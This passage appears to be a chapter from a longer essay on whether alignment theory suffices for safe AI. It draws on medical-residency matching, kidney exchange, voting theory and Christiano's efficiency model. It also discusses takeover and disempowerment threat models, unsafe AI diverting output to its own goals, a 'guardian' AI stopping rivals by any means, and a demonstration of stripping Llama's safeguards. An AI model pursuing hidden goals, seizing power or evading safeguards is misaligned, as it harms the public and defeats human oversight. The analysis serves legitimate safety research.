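*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind from the point of view of older safety-critical industries. Engineers there use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it. Buhl and colleagues do plan for continued training while the system is in use, and they say the company should ideally provide evidence that it will follow its own procedures, for example by committing to regular outside checks.

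## Matching doctors and kidney donors: theory applied to institutions

Whether an AI company follows its own procedures depends on its managers and on whoever checks their work, and no theorem about debate can settle that. But theorists study people and institutions too. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Mechanism design uses it to write rules under which self-interested people produce the result the designer wants. If this works well enough, someone who believes the sufficiency claim has a good reply to the previous cases, which is that the social and institutional layers could have theoretical foundations of their own.

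The best-documented success is the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. It is a favourable test for theory because the theorists had precise results and the institution asked for their help.

### Hiring two years early

*The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes how hospitals competed for good medical students by offering residencies, a new doctor's first job, earlier and earlier. By the 1940s they were hiring students two years before graduation, when nobody knew how well the students would do or which branch of medicine they would like.

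In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. This stopped the early hiring, but a student with one offer and a place on the waiting list for a better job would then delay her answer as long as she could. The waiting lists hardly moved, and then everyone decided in a rush. Many regretted their choices, and some broke their promises.

In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a central clearing house, now the National Resident Matching Program. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but then each submitted a ranked list, and an algorithm assigned students to hospitals. The clearing house filled over 95% of the positions into the 1970s.

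### Stable matching

The theory came from Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. They called a matching *stable* if no applicant and college would both rather have each other than what they got. Such a pair makes a matching unstable because the two can make a private deal.

Suppose three hospitals have one job each, and these are everyone's rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
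|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | City | Valley | Lakeside |
| Ben | Lakeside | Valley | City |
| Chloe | City | Lakeside | Valley |
| City | Ben | Amira | Chloe |
| Lakeside | Chloe | Ben | Amira |
| Valley | Amira | Ben | Chloe |

In Gale and Shapley's procedure, each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. The hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest.

1. Amira and Chloe apply to City, and Ben applies to Lakeside. City keeps Amira and rejects Chloe. Lakeside keeps Ben.
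2. Chloe applies to Lakeside, which prefers her and rejects Ben.
3. Ben applies to Valley, which keeps him. Nobody is left to reject, so the matches become final.

Amira gets City, Chloe gets Lakeside and Ben gets Valley. Ben would rather be at Lakeside, but Lakeside prefers Chloe. Whatever the lists look like, any hospital a doctor prefers to her own will prefer the doctor it has. She has already applied there and been turned down for someone it liked better, and the hospital has since replaced that doctor only if it found one it liked even more. So a stable matching always exists.

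There may be more than one stable matching. If the hospitals make the offers instead, each gets its first choice immediately, which sends Ben to City and Amira to Valley. That is stable too, but Amira and Ben are both worse off. Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants apply, every applicant does at least as well as in any other stable matching.

They modestly wrote that they had entered "the world of mathematical make-believe". They also gave a simple example where the theorem fails. Four students must share two rooms. The first prefers the second, the second prefers the third, the third prefers the first, and all three like the fourth least. However they are paired, whoever rooms with the fourth will want to leave, and one of the other two will agree to room with him.

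The medical profession found its matching algorithm by trial and error and adopted it in 1951, 11 years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. In 1984, Roth discovered that it was equivalent to the version of Gale and Shapley's algorithm in which hospitals make the offers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave a different order when Shapley and Roth won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. Its statement, which the Mathematical Association of America quotes, described a path from abstract theory in the 1960s to practical solutions.

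The theory still explained why some clearing houses last, which trial and error had not. In the 1960s the British city of Newcastle tried a rule that multiplied the two rankings for each pair and matched the pairs with the lowest products first, with ties going to the doctor's first choice. On the lists above, this matches Amira with City and Ben with Lakeside, leaving Chloe with Valley. But Chloe and Lakeside prefer each other to their matches, and they could find this out with one phone call. Chloe could also have got Lakeside by pretending it was her first choice, or by agreeing a match with the hospital months earlier.

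Roth compares eight British schemes. The two stable ones survived, and four of the six unstable ones collapsed. The two unstable schemes that survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, were the smallest, and each served a single medical school. The regions differed in other ways, so he and John Kagel also tested the Newcastle rule in a laboratory against the stable one from Edinburgh. Groups of 12 people played firms and workers for money, and lost a dollar or two if they made a deal early. After some practice, people using the stable rule made fewer early deals, while those using the Newcastle rule did not.

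### Couples

By the 1980s many new doctors were married to each other and wanted two jobs in the same city. The clearing house at first asked each couple to name a "leading member", matched that person as usual, and then looked for a nearby job for the other. A couple could end up with one very good job and one very bad one in Boston, even though two hospitals in New York would gladly have taken them both. Roth points out that neither spouse can be happier than the other. Many couples avoided the match and found jobs on their own until a new rule let them rank pairs of jobs.

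That rule brought couples back, but the theorem doesn't hold under it. Suppose Dana and Eli will accept only one pair of jobs, Dana at City and Eli at Lakeside. Farah is single and prefers City to Lakeside. City prefers Dana to Farah, and Lakeside prefers Farah to Eli. If the couple have the jobs, Farah can take Eli's place at Lakeside. Dana then leaves too, so Farah moves to the empty job at City. Now Lakeside is empty and City would rather have Dana, so the couple come back. No stable matching exists in this case.

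In the mid-1990s students began to suspect that the match favoured hospitals and that clever applicants could manipulate it. The board hired Roth in 1995 to design a new algorithm, in which doctors would do the applying. He had written a standard book on matching, but its only results that covered markets with couples were counterexamples, and he couldn't use them to work out how often problems would occur.

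Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, published in 1999, report how they found out. They took the lists that doctors and hospitals had really submitted and ran them through both the old algorithm and the new one:

| Year | Applicants | Applicants in couples | Matched differently by the new algorithm | Of these, better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 694 | 20 | 12 |
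| 1993 | 20,916 | 854 | 16 | 16 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 892 | 20 | 11 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 998 | 14 | 14 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 1,008 | 21 | 12 |

Which side did the applying changed the match for two of the three doctors in the earlier example, but for only 91 of about 111,000 American doctors. In a market without couples and other complications, all 91 would have done better under the new algorithm, but 26 of them did worse. The theorem's conclusion therefore failed in the American market, though only for a few doctors. Roth and Peranson found a stable matching in every year they examined.

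They also had to decide details that the theory didn't cover. Without couples, the order in which the computer processes applicants makes no difference. With couples it might, and it could also send the program into a loop, as with Dana, Eli and Farah. The order turned out to have little effect on who got which job. But one run on the 1994 data with the couples first went into 59 loops, and runs with the couples last went into none, so they put the couples last.

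The choice of algorithm mattered so little because doctors can attend only so many interviews, and therefore rank few hospitals. Roth and Peranson simulated thousands of markets without couples. When 1,000 doctors each ranked every hospital at random, over 90% of them got different jobs in different stable matchings. When each doctor ranked only 15 hospitals in a market of more than 10,000, fewer than 0.1% did. The limit on interviews happened to make the problem much easier, and it also left little room for manipulation. At most 22 applicants in any of the five years could have gained under the old algorithm by shortening their lists, and they had no way of knowing who they were.

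Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013) later proved, in *Matching with Couples*, that a stable matching exists when couples are few and lists are short compared with the size of the market. Better theory could therefore have supplied part of what was missing, but this result came about 15 years after the match needed it. Applying it would still have required checking how many couples were in the match and how long the lists were.

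The new algorithm also needed political support. The board kept the final decision, and Roth posted interim reports online and travelled to explain the results to residency programme directors. The change affected so few applicants that no group of hospitals had much to lose, and the board adopted it in 1997 without the bitter fight people had expected. A few years later some residents sued, claiming that the match held down their pay. Congress ended the legal threat in 2004 by protecting the match from antitrust law.

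### Roth's bridge

Roth explains what he learned from this with another bridge. In the simple model of a suspension bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. The model is elegant, and engineers need it. But metal, soil, wind and water also affect a real bridge. Engineers can't answer many of the questions these raise with equations alone, so they use physical or computer models. Roth compares Gale and Shapley's theorem to the simple model with rigid beams, and couples to the wind it leaves out.

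The match is excellent evidence for the guidance claim. The theory suggested the shape of the algorithm, and Roth knew from it to look for stability. He also knew from it which experiments to run, since nobody could have tried every possible way for 20,000 people to misreport their preferences. But he says it gave him no sense of magnitudes. He calls it "unanticipated good luck" that the problems with couples turned out to be small, and a designer in another field can't count on the same luck.

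Auctions of radio frequencies gave designers more trouble. In an Australian sale of television licences, the next highest bid was supposed to take effect if the winner withdrew. One newcomer made the highest bid and several of the next highest, then withdrew them one by one and bought two licences for far less than it had first offered. The American regulator learned from this and made bidders pay for withdrawals. But bidders in its own early auctions threatened rivals by ending six-digit bids with the three-digit code of a licence they wanted the rival to leave alone. In 1997 the regulator began to allow only preset bid amounts. The economists who designed these auctions were among the best in the world, but the rules still needed repairs every few years.

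### Kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Nobody may pay for a kidney, so this is a market without money. Shapley and Herbert Scarf had published a model of such a market in 1974, in which people trade houses. Each person points to the house they like best. At least one circle must form, and the people in it trade and leave. The others then point again, choosing from the houses that remain. Roth later proved that nobody can gain by lying about their favourite.

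In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted this to kidneys, with each patient's donor in place of the house. Their procedure could produce long circles, which surgeons in New England told them were impractical. A donor can legally back out at any time. If Paul backs out after his wife has received her kidney, another patient has lost a donor and has nothing to trade. So all the operations have to happen at once. Two pairs need four operating rooms and four surgical teams, and five pairs would need ten of each. The economists then worked out a theory for swaps between two pairs.

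Surgeons later got round this limit with chains of transplants, which don't have to be simultaneous. A chain begins when someone gives a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing in return. That patient's relative then gives a kidney to the next patient, whose relative gives to the one after. Each patient receives a kidney before their own relative gives one, so if a donor backs out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has a relative whose kidney can be offered in another exchange. One chain that began in 2007 produced ten transplants over eight months.

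The law was another obstacle. Since 1984 it had been a federal crime to give or receive an organ for "valuable consideration", punishable by up to five years in prison. Hospitals had been arranging a few swaps without being sure whether a kidney given in return for a kidney counted as payment. In December 2007 Congress passed the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act, which clarified that the ban doesn't cover paired donation. No result about trading circles could have settled that question, because it depended on what legislators were willing to allow.

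Hospitals remain a problem because they can arrange easy swaps themselves and send only their hard-to-match patients to a national exchange, which then has few good matches to offer. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing this and related problems could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. Theorists have proposed remedies, such as giving hospitals credit for the easy-to-match pairs they contribute, but hospitals and exchanges would have to agree to use them.

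### Arrow's theorem and aligning AI with many people

Each doctor in the match cared about her own job and received her own placement, so no one had to decide what was best for doctors as a group. But an AI system that serves millions of people often has to follow one policy for all of them, and theory shows that there is a limit to how well anyone can choose that policy.

Suppose a worried user describes a lump to a chatbot. It could guess what the lump is, give general information, or just tell the user to see a doctor. Three people rank these answers:

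- Ann: guess, information, doctor
- Raj: information, doctor, guess
- Cara: doctor, guess, information

Ann and Cara prefer a guess over information, Ann and Raj prefer information over sending the user to a doctor, and Raj and Cara prefer sending the user to a doctor over a guess. Each option therefore loses to another by majority vote, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first votes between a guess and information, for example, the guess wins and then loses to sending the user to a doctor.

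Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully escape this. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Then the rule must be a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always decides.

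Abhilash Mishra argued in 2023 that results like this rule out any single democratic way to align an AI system with everyone, and that developers should align systems with narrower groups. The first claim is right, because every voting rule gives up something that people might want. But it doesn't follow that fair choices are impossible or that all rules are equally bad. Like the example of Dana, Eli and Farah, Arrow's theorem shows that something can go wrong, but not how often. If three people rank three options at random, a circle appears in 12 cases out of 216, or about 6% of the time. Real opinions often have more structure. Cara is unusual because she prefers both the boldest answer and the most cautious one to the one in between. If she ranked information second, it would beat both alternatives. Arrow's theorem also assumes that people only give rankings. If they can say how strongly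 they feel, other rules become possible, though someone then has to compare the strength of Ann's feelings with Cara's.

Developers already combine people's preferences, perhaps without thinking of it as voting, because they commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (who also worked on the off-switch game) showed in 2023 that when people disagree, the usual method in effect uses the Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats on each person's list. Suppose three people share Ann's ranking and two share Raj's. The guess scores 6, information scores 7 and the doctor scores 2, so the model learns to give information, though three of the five people would rather have a guess. The guess would have won if the comparisons had left out the doctor, so an engineer who chooses which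 answers to compare may be deciding the result.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use voting theory to make such choices openly. They list the questions to answer, including whose opinions to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. The theory is very useful for deciding how to combine opinions, but it can't determine whether people in other countries, or people who are affected by the system without using it, should have a vote.

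### What AI governance would need

The doctors' match had a narrow goal, a stable matching, which a computer can check using the ranked lists from doctors and hospitals. Nobody had to agree on what makes a good doctor. The match does not address other problems, such as how many hours residents work. Governments that want AI to be safe have no such lists to check against, and people disagree about which harms matter most.

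The match also had a central clearing house that nearly every hospital and student used, so its board could change the algorithm for the whole country with one vote. AI developers and their customers have no comparable intermediary, and an agreement between developers in one country doesn't bind those in another.

Some parts of AI governance are closer to the doctor match. For example, companies that choose and pay their own safety auditors give those auditors a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for the same problem with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported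 more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A government could assign AI auditors in the same way. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe but have no comparable instrument for testing whether a model would deceive its users.

Finally, the people in the match wanted it to work. They had lived through the chaos without it, and because the match was stable, no hospital and doctor could both do better by making a private deal. Patients with kidney failure are even more willing to take part. But stability depends only on the preferences of the people inside the match. Two AI developers might both be happy with an arrangement that puts everyone else at risk, and a developer that ignores a safety agreement may reach the market before those that keep it.

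## Safe AI systems in a competitive society

A developer's temptation to break a safety agreement depends on how much it would gain. To study that gain separately from the technical problem, suppose somebody has solved the technical problem for one system by building an AI that does what its user wants. Other people still have to choose this AI over the alternatives, and some of its users may want harmful things.

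### Christiano's model

Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate, worked out a simple model of that choice in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The model uses two definitions:

- A system is *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system that people could build at the time. A system that costs twice as much as the best alternative is 50% efficient.
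- A system is *safe* if it applies its efforts as its users would want. Christiano measures this by the share of the output that the user captures. The rest goes to some other goal.

If a system is both perfectly safe and fully efficient, nobody can get more out of an unsafe one, so society doesn't need an agreement to discourage people from using unsafe systems.

A firm may choose an unsafe AI system if the safe one is less efficient. Suppose one system is perfectly safe but 50% efficient, and another is fully efficient but diverts 20% of its output to goals of its own. For the same money, the firm gets 50 units of output from the safe system and 80 from the unsafe one. A firm that cares only about its own returns will choose the unsafe system. If engineers raise the safe system's efficiency to 90%, the firm gets 90 units from it and will switch without any law requiring it to.

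Some people might use unsafe systems for other reasons, such as sharing the system's goals or being paid by someone who does. A better safe system wouldn't persuade these people to switch, but it would stop their wealth from growing faster than everyone else's.

Christiano estimates that if unsafe systems were ten times as productive, the relative influence of the people and machines behind them would rise 30-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple one gives nearly the same range. Let safe capital grow at a rate *g* per year and unsafe capital at *k* times that rate, with all the proceeds reinvested continuously. After *t* years, the ratio of unsafe to safe capital has grown by a factor of

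e<sup>(*k* − 1)*gt*</sup>

The table gives this formula's results for a tenfold gap and a 10% gap. The last column is for the case where unsafe capital starts at 0.1% of the total.

| Safe capital grows by | Unsafe capital grows by | Rise in the ratio over ten years | Time until half of all capital is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 40% a year | 37-fold | 19 years |
| 7.7% a year | 77% a year | about 1,000-fold | 10 years |
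| 4% a year | 4.4% a year | 4% | about 1,700 years |
| 40% a year | 44% a year | 49% | about 170 years |

These figures are only arithmetic, and they are sensitive to details. If investors reinvest once a year instead of continuously, the first two rises shrink to about 20-fold and 140-fold. The last row shows that a 10% gap matters more if AI makes the whole economy grow ten times as fast.

Christiano expects that society could probably cope if safe AI systems were only 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but he doubts that it could cope with a tenfold difference. If unsafe systems are only slightly better, regulators only have to slightly disadvantage the people who use them. Informal pressure would help too, since engineers generally prefer to work on projects that they think benefit people. But he would be surprised if governments could agree to block systems that were many times more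 efficient, and he points to how hard they have found nuclear disarmament.

He concludes that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, and that researchers don't have to reach 100%. He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which one project goes from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks, though he doesn't think this is likely. That project could perhaps use a safe system that took ten weeks instead of one to get ahead of the world, unless a rival was close behind.

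The model is a good example of how theory can help engineers, because it turns a vague question about how much productivity to give up for safety into a target. But it assumes that growth rises in proportion to productivity, that influence is proportional to wealth, that the productivity gap between safe and unsafe systems lasts for years, and that nobody confiscates the unsafe capital. Christiano's view that society can cope with a 10% gap is a judgement about politics, which he doesn't derive from the model.

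### The cost of knowing that a system is safe

AI researchers often call the extra cost of a safe system the "alignment tax". Krueger (2023) said in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, that he hates this term because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Much of the extra time and work goes into finding out whether the system is safe. A company may take weeks to discuss a result and choose its next step, while an AI left to itself might do so in milliseconds. So even a perfectly aligned system could be much less efficient if its owners insist on checking its work.

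*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same pressure and concludes that firms will find it profitable to use AI work they haven't verified. It also predicts a shortage of people who can verify it, because experts learn their trade in the junior jobs that firms automate first. Firms could use a second AI to check the first, but they would gain false confidence if both had the same blind spots.

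Krueger adds that the developer bears only a tiny part of the risk. He imagines a company that can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The owner's chance of dying is one in a million, about the risk of driving a few hundred miles. If companies launched a thousand such systems every year, the chance of extinction would reach about 1% in a decade, though each owner could say that their system added almost nothing.

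### Critch's two myths

Christiano's definition of safety leaves open what the user does with the output. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about extinction risk for about 15 years, thinks many of his colleagues forget this. He says they want a research area that is certain to help humanity, so that they don't have to think about company ethics or geopolitics, but that no such area exists.

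He first argues that whether advances in AI safety or alignment help humanity depends on the state humanity is in. An obedient AI can help its user write the code for an unsafe AI. Tools for understanding the inside of a model help developers build the next model faster. A truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone building something dangerous. One reader suggested the plainer example of a dictator using a corrigible AI to enforce his rule.

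The second myth is that technical research divides neatly into safety work, which protects people, and capabilities work, which brings powerful AI closer. Critch says that alignment research almost always brings powerful AI closer too, because companies immediately use it to make better products and better tools for their own programmers. He also denies that getting powerful AI sooner is always worse. If computing power builds up while progress is slow, a later breakthrough could use all of it at once. Krueger finds this argument less convincing and expects a much larger jump when companies stop waiting for people to make decisions.

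Readers raised three objections to Critch's first claim. One reader said the claim depends on what "alignment" means, because if an AI obeys somebody who then destroys the world, the AI was aligned and something else went wrong. This reader also thought work on obedience could still help on average. Suppose an AI that ignores its instructions has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and people who misuse an obedient AI have a 5% chance. Research that halves the first risk and raises the second to 8% lowers the total from 25% to 18%. But if the risks started at 5% and 20%, and the research changed them by the same proportions, the total would rise to 34.5%. Nobody can tell which case we are in by studying the AI alone.

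Another reader suggested an AI that learns what humans value and acts on those values instead of following orders. If evolution has given all humans much the same values, such an AI might learn the same ones whoever built it. The reader admitted that these are strong assumptions and agreed with Critch about most alignment research. A further difficulty is that people's views of a good life change, and few of us would want to live in a utopia designed by someone born 3,000 years ago.

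The third objection was that some work plainly does good, such as a public demonstration of how to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. Somebody replied that the demonstration did good because the researchers published it, and that a shady company could keep the same findings to itself and use them to remove the safeguards.

That reply supports Critch. None of the objections shows that a technical advance is safe no matter who receives it, though the one about obedience gives researchers a good reason to carry on. Critch wants them to think through who will use their results and for what, but he doesn't ask them to stop. He admits that he has no simple method for working this out.

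### A second developer

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines that one developer solves the extremely hard problem of building a harmless AI. Another developer sees how good it is and decides to build their own, but is careless, and the second AI kills everyone. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* similarly argues that every later artificial general intelligence must also be safe, or the existing ones must stop it. If each of 100 developers independently has a 99% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%.

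Christiano's model treats influence as proportional to wealth, so it doesn't capture this danger. In the model, a careless developer with 0.1% of the world's capital has 0.1% of the influence, and closing the efficiency gap keeps that share from growing. But if 0.1% of the capital is enough to start a lethal pandemic, making everyone else's AI just as efficient does little to prevent it.

How much harm a single unsafe AI system could do depends on how well people can limit the damage. dynomight borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. People in that world could reduce the deaths from each bomb by spreading out. The largest American warhead causes heavy damage within about three kilometres. About 1,200 people would live in an area that size at the average population density of the continental United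 States, compared with about 800,000 at the density of Manhattan. Spreading out works less well against an intelligent enemy. If people divided themselves into isolated communities to stop a disease, an AI could design one that birds carry.

Another possibility is to build a guardian, a safe AI that protects people from unsafe ones. But many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guardian. If it can only answer questions, it can't stop another AI from acting, and if its owners keep it cut off from the world, it can't protect the nuclear launch codes. A guardian with enough power to do the job would have to control weapons and watch for new diseases. Even then, dynomight thinks one of three things would have to be true: the guardian stops anyone from building another AI, by whatever means necessary; it has such a long lead that nobody ever catches up; or making an AI safe doesn't make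 it any less effective, which is Christiano's condition of full efficiency.

Governments could also try to ban dangerous AI projects. One reader objected that bans mostly stop conscientious developers, and suggested tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials instead. This is similar to ARIA's recent decision to work on making society more resilient. Neither bans nor resilience work follows from knowing how to build a safe AI.

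### Gradual disempowerment

Society could go wrong even with careful developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control even if no AI seizes power and every AI does its assigned task. Its co-authors include Krueger and ARIA's Nora Ammann.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that economies and governments need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend the money on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

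AI could end the dependence of firms and governments on people's work. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do almost any mental work more cheaply, they will have less work to move to. A firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers will worry about falling behind its rivals.

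This could happen while people are getting richer. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large and the workers' share falls from 60% to 12%. Workers then earn twice as much as before but have far less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 3%, workers earn half as much as before, and they may have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs. They also describe a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so a few years of rising wages wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

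They expect something similar in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write and share material could remove this limit. The paper gives a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot sometimes became an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online. Other companies collected them as training data, and some of their later models slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

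Even a healthy government can move the problem elsewhere when it repairs a failing economy. If it taxes AI companies and uses the money to support its citizens, they come to depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments have often neglected their people. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers and became democracies about two generations after they began investing in schools. These comparisons show that a government's dependence on its people probably matters, but not how much. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Even the richest oil state still needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order, so there is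 no precedent for a government that doesn't need people at all.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In its model, an AI doesn't care about people and deals with them only because it needs their work. Trade and bargaining can secure the share of resources that people need only while that share is smaller than what the AI would lose without their work plus what it would lose in a conflict. Suppose that people need 20 units, and that the AI would lose 15 without their work and 10 in a conflict. The total is 25, so their share is secure. Once the AI no longer needs their work, the total falls to 10, which is too low to secure the 20 units they need.

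The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that cares about its users, but it might still describe a company or an army that owns such an AI and doesn't care about the public. According to the paper, laws would also protect people if they still had force after people lost their bargaining power. This condition is important, but a mathematician can't make a government keep such laws.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like this contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real people notice what is happening and organise against it. People also act on what they expect. A rumour can bankrupt a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause serious conflict before the AI exists.

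This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on winning over politicians and the public. Neither side has measured whether resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. In an online discussion of the paper, one defender noted that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. A critic answered that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and people will notice if they lose power to AI through that kind of open conflict.

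### Aligning institutions as well

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, also think that aligning single AI systems isn't enough. They want AI systems and institutions to be aligned at the same time. Their main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection with friends. The recommendation program measures this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. All three may do well by these measures while the user scrolls late into the night and feels lonely.

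Edelman and colleagues partly blame how designers represent what people value. Many systems use preferences inferred from people's choices. A choice can come from a deeply held value, an addiction or pressure from friends, and a ranking of choices doesn't show which. Other designers write principles in ordinary language, but these are often too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could reasonably give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions.

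One proposal is to build *thick models of value*, which would record why people value something and how it relates to their other values. Kidney exchange is on the proposal's list of designs based on preferences, and it works well, presumably because a patient's preference for a compatible kidney doesn't come from an addiction or a passing fashion. Thick models should matter more for products such as chatbots, where what people click on can be very different from what they would endorse on reflection.

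The main evidence comes from an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues. They asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Some who had wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible decided on reflection that they cared about her being able to talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

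That is an impressive result on such a divisive subject. But it shows only that people accept a way of collecting values, which is the first step. The study didn't test whether a company would build those values into its product if the product then earned less.

Edelman and colleagues propose to address that problem through an intermediary that would bargain with AI companies on behalf of thousands of customers. It would pay the companies according to how much the customers' lives improved by the customers' own standards. A company could then profit by helping people instead of keeping them hooked. But it could also profit by making their lives look better than they were, so the scheme depends on a measure of wellbeing that companies can't manipulate. They list this as an open question and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Better theory might supply the measure, but someone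 would still have to persuade customers to join and companies to accept the contracts while their rivals went on selling engagement.

The same gap appears between an individual's choices and the wider world. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that someone can see their situation clearly and act on their own values, yet live in a world that ignores those values. So giving everyone a better assistant wouldn't be enough to align the institutions around them.

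### Whether aligned AI would fix institutions

Some critics think these worries leave out the most useful thing about an aligned AI, which is that people could ask it for help. If they are right, this may be the best defence of the sufficiency claim. People would only need a theory good enough to build one kind of aligned AI, and could then get that AI's solutions for the other layers.

An argument that alignment would be enough appears in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose alignment takes so few resources that nearly everyone has an AI adviser that is cleverer than any human expert and on their side. People don't want to lose control of their future, so they would ask the AI what was going to happen and what they could do about it. It would warn them and suggest responses, perhaps including kinds of agreement that nobody has thought of. If they ended up powerless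 anyway, the AI would have failed to do what they wanted, so it wouldn't really have been aligned.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and that it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that would do better. It also argues that because the problem would develop slowly, people could wait until they understood it and then use AI to respond. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly claims that corrigibility, at least in one sense of the word, would solve the problem.

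An AI could plausibly look for better rules for an institution, much as Roth did for the doctors' match, and test them on far more cases. But a good proposal isn't enough if people don't want to hear it. One participant in the discussion suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that follows people's preferences can't make them wiser than they want to be. For example, someone may prefer not to question a religious belief or cause trouble at work. An AI that respects this is doing what they want, even if they regret it later. Its developers could train it to push people towards wiser choices, but then the developers would decide what counts as wise, and users would have less control.

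Another participant answered that not everyone has to listen to good advice. If only 1% of people take it, they can keep their share of influence over the future and perhaps help others to do the same. Human influence might fall a hundredfold as the other 99% lose their share, but this would happen only once, and some influence would remain.

The argument also assumes that the AI works for the people who are losing power. In practice, companies and governments will control the most capable systems. A citizen's AI might conclude that the country needs a radical change of government, but if the government has set the limits on what such systems may do, the AI may have to refuse to say more. Krueger compares two extreme cases. If everyone woke up a thousand times smarter, people would immediately find and exploit flaws in today's laws and customs. If only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke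 up a million times smarter, he would have enormous power over everyone else. Aligning AI with its users resembles the first case, and aligning it with its developers resembles the second.

Several critics accept this and conclude that a small group of people would hold power, rather than humans losing it altogether. They expect companies run by AI to keep paying their shareholders. This may be right, but people who own no shares would receive none of that money. One commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, even with good advice. Only legislators or regulators could change that rule, even if people had an aligned AI to explain it to them.

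Rival countries would have a further problem even if each had an AI diplomat perfectly aligned with its own government. The diplomats might see that an agreement would benefit everyone, but there is usually no single correct way to divide the benefits. Each might try to gain an advantage by committing early to a demand it couldn't back down from. Cleverer diplomats might be better at finding a compromise, but also at making such commitments.

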